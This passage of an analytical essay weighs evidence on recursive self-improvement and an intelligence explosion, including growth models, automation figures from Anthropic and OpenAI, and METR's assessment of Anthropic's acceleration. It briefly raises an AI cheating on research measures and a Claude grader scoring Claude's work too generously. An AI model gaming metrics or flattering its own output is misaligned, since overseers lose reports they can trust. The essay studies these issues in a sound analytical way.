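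Thorstad also argues more generally that a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, and that sustained acceleration is rare. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted reasonably well for a time, as the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Then growth slowed, and when the date passed last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

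Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies spent vastly more on research, whose productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

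Bottlenecks and physical limits would slow self-improvement further. By the logic of Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the process can't be sped up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Computers have improved far more in speed and memory than in anything resembling intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

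A tenfold limit on speed rules out an instant explosion, but it still allows a decade of progress in a year. Physical limits exist, but they aren't necessarily near. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold before such limits became a serious obstacle. Thorstad also relies on chess and Go ratings, which have the same problem as Felten's evidence. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has grown at least exponentially in recent years. But Forethought warns against relying on that measure, because a system could complete such tasks of any length with perfect reliability and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

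*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' recent criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It maintains that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. This is compatible with most of what Thorstad argues, because he argues mainly against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude.

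### Harder ideas, more researchers

Research productivity is declining as ideas get harder to find, and this slows progress if the number of researchers stays the same. In self-improvement, that number grows too, because more efficient AI lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Whether progress fades depends on which grows faster, the number of researchers or the difficulty of finding new ideas.

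Forethought sets this out using a model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1 − β</sup>

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, then labour is proportional to efficiency, and A can replace L. This turns the equation into the earlier growth curve with

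r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. In other words, self-improvement accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency.

Thorstad's own example passes this test easily. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so keeping the pace constant took 18 times as much research effort, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. Ideas were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if the chips had done the research themselves. The example shows that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with explosive growth. It doesn't prove that chips could have produced such growth, since much of the money went on equipment and factories that thinking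 can't replace.

The same caution applies to the latest evidence about AI. In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a growth model to data on AI progress. They found that progress has sped up but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the one before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their argument. This does make an explosion less likely, as they argue. But in Jones's model, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero, and an explosion is impossible only if β is at least as large as λ.

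*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to estimate whether current trends are past that kind of threshold. It separates two ways AI progress helps AI research. More capable systems can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient systems do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. With compute and human labour held fixed, acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, but efficiency is on the borderline. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else in the model combined.

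*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) follows an improvement round each feedback loop. If 1% more capability led to 0.8% more research, and 1% more research led to 1.1% more capability, then a 1% improvement in capability would lead to a further 0.88% improvement, and the process would fade. The product of these responses plays much the same role as k. A rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but are getting stronger. According to the paper, AI might also get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting equally better at other valuable work. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, wrote the paper with seven other economists (METR, 2026).

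These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Wu asks whether the loops are strong enough now, when people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli asks where recent trends lead. Neither estimate gives much support for certainty about the outcome, because the quantities lie close to a threshold, where small errors change the answer completely, as the table of k values showed.

### Whether thinking can replace computing

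Jones's equation, as used above, treats compute only as a way to run more AI researchers. But researchers also need compute for the experiments that many of their ideas require. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If the compute for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have about a thousandth of what a human researcher has today.

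How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is 0.5, and labour and compute start out equally important, the speed of research relative to today is

2 / (1/L + 1/C)

where L and C are labour and compute as multiples of their present levels. If C stays at 1, the speed can never exceed 2, however large L becomes. The table applies the standard formula to other values as well.

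| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

The outcome depends mostly on this number, which nobody knows. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. When they changed what counts as an experiment to reflect the growing size of frontier experiments, they found from the same data that labour and compute were complements, so extra labour would soon be of little use.

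More data of the same kind may not help much, because companies have been adding staff and compute together. No company has had a thousand times more researchers with the same number of chips, so any estimate for that case has to extrapolate far beyond the observed data.

Self-improvement could plausibly accelerate because better researchers waste fewer experiments and more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. Better researchers can also learn more from small trials, but such trials can miss designs like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss how millions of automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. I find this the most convincing reason to expect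 a bottleneck, because greater intelligence doesn't let a researcher predict how a large model will behave if small ones show no sign of it.

Compute need not stay fixed, though. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the feedback loop in which AI improves software from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one area of research helps the others, and how a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes the growth curve go vertical within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

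The six-year figure starts from the large assumption that software research needs no people. And if research runs short of chips, it depends on the slow loops that supply them. A company that needs more chips than existing factories can make has to wait for new factories, which take years to build however quickly an AI can design the chips.

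## What automated AI research has shown so far

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. These are the first detailed measurements of the feedback that the growth models describe, and most of them measure speed. Premise 4 of the Lego objection is instead about whether an AI system can find the new arrangement that a better system needs. A company could get twice as much done with AI even if people still came up with all the important ideas.

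### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work at level 5.

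According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people at the company do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude may be too generous when grading Claude's work, but that bias would explain the rise only if it had grown enormously in six months.

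OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company wants to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to The Rundown AI, the company calculates agent-workdays by dividing its agents' total running time by eight hours, so the figure measures running time, not useful research. It is equivalent to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. At public prices, the median researcher's daily use would cost just over $600, while a tenth of researchers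 each use more than $7,000 worth a day.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research. Anthropic's engineers were adding code eight times as fast per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. A METR note (2026) suggests several reasons. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also make people twenty times faster at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may write code that doesn't help their research, because writing it with AI is fun.

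### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the models themselves. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which the team did not ask to try. METR took no payment.

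The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR also had evidence besides benchmarks, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

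Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise much the same pace as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this reading out. METR more cautiously says that a lasting change now looks more plausible than a one-time jump.

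Other comparisons make the acceleration look smaller. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes the following year look faster.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company said in a document published in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

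### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, half of Anthropic's current progress comes from the acceleration, so AI's help accounts for about 40% of the total.

METR had Anthropic's internal figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the doubling in pace. Compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it could explain a doubling only if its growth had sped up. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff have not reached a consensus on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

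Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are missing too. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

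The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations put efficiency gains near the threshold for self-sustaining progress, thinks that 80% is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but said nothing similar about the compute that researchers use for experiments. His argument uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

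(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (compute for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas to test, so it becomes worthwhile for the company to give them K times as much compute for testing. Progress becomes K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup> = K times as fast. Splitting the credit by the exponents attributes 55% of the speedup to AI and 45% to compute. With the same split, METR's 80% becomes 44% of the acceleration from AI and 36% from the added compute.

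The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much the company uses. If the unit cost rises with use, the company will add less compute and AI will account for a larger share of the progress. But Tadepalli finds that the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back up to 80%.

AI could fairly be credited with the whole increase over the past year, because without it there would have been no reason to run the extra experiments. But separating AI's contribution from that of extra compute matters for predicting the next few years. A software feedback loop can't make its own chips, so the part of the acceleration that came from extra compute will continue only while Anthropic can keep getting more.

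### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that better software and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

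Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays the same, the pace of software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is therefore that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten.

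In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that AI sped up their own work by a factor of about twelve on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure may be luck, since METR guessed in a July note that research would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Nobody knows how much extra labour it takes to produce a given acceleration, so it is hard to predict how much the next increase in labour would speed up research.

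Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data fit a trend that became steeper in late 2025, but a compounding acceleration would keep making the trend steeper, and one year of data can hardly show that. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI has to multiply researchers' labour by more and more just to hold the present pace as ideas get harder to find. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

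Ramez Naam, the futurist who doubts that a million agents would add much intelligence, reached a very different conclusion a few weeks before METR's report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the model of repeated redesign, this corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, about as weak as the feedback in a compiler that compiles itself. An improvement of 10 units would lead to only about 1 to 2.5 more units in total, however many rounds followed.

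Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and that narrow superintelligence exists. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive increases in what AI does yield sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no signs of acceleration.

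METR's findings count against that last point, but much less against the others. Cotra agrees with Naam that progress takes more and more effort. They disagree about how much of AI's help remains after it offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If METR is right that AI causes most of a doubling, a good deal remains, at least for now, and I would expect Naam's estimate of the loop to rise. Naam asks for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too.

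### From delegated tasks to an explosion

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people read too much into Anthropic's automation chart. In a Substack note from September, he separates six things that they tend to confuse, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

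Narayanan's evidence for the first gap comes from programming. A year ago, many people hoped or feared that software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, and they still need programmers. They deliver software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same when AI leads nearly all research tasks.

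Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. But Narayanan expects essential work to remain between the specified tasks, even if AI does all of them. He expects people to have to do this work because it is hard to formalise, which will limit the pace of the whole process.

More output may also fail to speed up progress. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed, a pattern he calls the production-progress paradox. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models tend towards the same ideas. Productivity is visible immediately, but progress often becomes clear only years later, so an organisation can easily pursue productivity instead.

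AI research that still involves people is not recursive self-improvement, even if it moves much faster. Narayanan thinks people should stay involved, since this is how they stay in control. OpenAI says it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely, and according to Fortune (2026), it admits it does not yet know how. So companies could choose to keep people involved. Even if a company fully automated its research, Narayanan would not expect superintelligence to follow, because the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems.

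METR has since provided some evidence that automating research can lead to faster progress. Anthropic automated a large share of its research tasks, and its models began to improve faster. This makes programming a less convincing precedent, but METR's result covers tasks with clear answers, and Narayanan was mainly worried about progress that nobody can measure yet. If everyone at a company now draws on the same model for ideas, the harm might not appear in the company's benchmark scores for years.

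### Who has the ideas

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest such contributions could come soon. OpenAI likewise says that people still set its research priorities and judge the results. Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This fits the Lego objection, because AI has supplied labour but better ideas and the chips to test them on are still scarce.

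But extra labour can help people find an arrangement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Selection depends on many trials, so faster trials lead to more discoveries even if people propose every candidate, though a lab still can't test an idea that nobody has proposed.

AI systems also find some new arrangements themselves, at least on a small scale. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These speedups, like AlphaEvolve's improvements at Google, come from rearranging code, and they save compute. They don't change how a model learns, so they can give it a new kind of ability only by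 freeing compute for a larger training run.

A more important discovery can speed up AI progress, as an earlier acceleration shows. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to train models to reason before they answer. It later analyzed four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several changes happened within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, so Epoch AI can't say how much each one contributed.

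People devised those methods. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time as Epoch's faster trend, so the new doubling appears to be in addition to the earlier one. The two accelerations are similar in size but are very different evidence about premise 4, because the first came from new arrangements that people found and the second, on METR's account, came mostly from AI helping people do research. An AI system that devised the next method as important as reasoning would show that premise 4 is false. Anthropic's redactions might conceal some smaller discoveries, but METR saw the redacted material and still concluded that AI does not yet make contributions of that importance to training on its own.

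### Whether AI research can be checked

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this to change soon, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. AI has made its fastest progress where a computer can check the results, and Patel argues that AI research has many such checks. He admits that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. But a system could be good at AI research and little else, and still build successors with broad abilities. He imagines such systems making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

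A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before a system can improve its score on a measure, someone has to define the measure so that a higher score means a better system and the AI can't cheat. Wu thinks that turning vague concepts into such measures is most of the work of building general AI. It also takes data and training environments, and Wu complained that Patel assumes AI will automate their production.

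Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pre-training, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open problems in mathematics it solves, or how soon a system trained only on text up to 1700 would work out general relativity. These measures don't depend on any particular design, so researchers could use them to recognize the value of a completely new one.

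Patel also argued that improvements in learning methods tend to help with much more than the measure that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. Patel said that most of the data-related gains in pre-training came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without being experts in the text's subject, so he saw no reason why AI couldn't do it.

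This is a good answer to the claim that no useful measures exist, but a less convincing argument that AI research is like mathematics. A proof is either correct or not, whereas researchers can't tell from a lower prediction error which new abilities a model will have. They can also miss a design in small trials if its advantage appears only in large models. Patel's test with old texts would avoid rewarding a system for remembering the answer, but it would require training a separate model, which is an expensive way to compare ideas.

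The history of data filtering also gives Wu some support. People had to decide what counted as good text before a classifier could select it. OpenAI says its researchers still make this kind of judgment, though Patel may be right that AI can take it over.

The video game test seems the most promising, because a research system could use it to search for the training method that sceptics say is missing. Wu's worry would still apply, since a method could do well on the games without making a model better at learning a job.

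### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by Kelly Hong, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This result is a reason to be cautious about METR's estimate, which relies mainly on a version of that index. A model can top the index and still fall short of an employee at real work, so rising scores don't by themselves show that models are becoming good researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve, and METR warns that models are close to the top score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

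AI agents may be missing creativity and judgment. When Narayanan and his collaborators had agents do open-ended research, the agents showed limits in both, though Narayanan thinks AI could overcome these limits in the near future. Such limits would fit premise 4 well, because a researcher who rarely has new ideas, or can't tell which ones are worth pursuing, is unlikely to discover a replacement for the transformer.

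But they wouldn't show that AI systems are incapable of original work. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. Feedback may partly explain the difference. In mathematics, a failed proof doesn't pass the checker, so the system gets a signal to try something else. In open-ended research, a model has to judge without that signal whether its first idea is dull or a second one would be better.

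A further experiment could help distinguish a lack of ideas from a lack of judgment. Researchers could ask a model for a hundred different approaches to the same research problem and have experts pick the best without knowing where the approaches came from. If even the best approach reused familiar ideas, the model would lack originality. If the experts found something new and valuable that the model had ranked near the bottom, better judgment would help more than better ideas.
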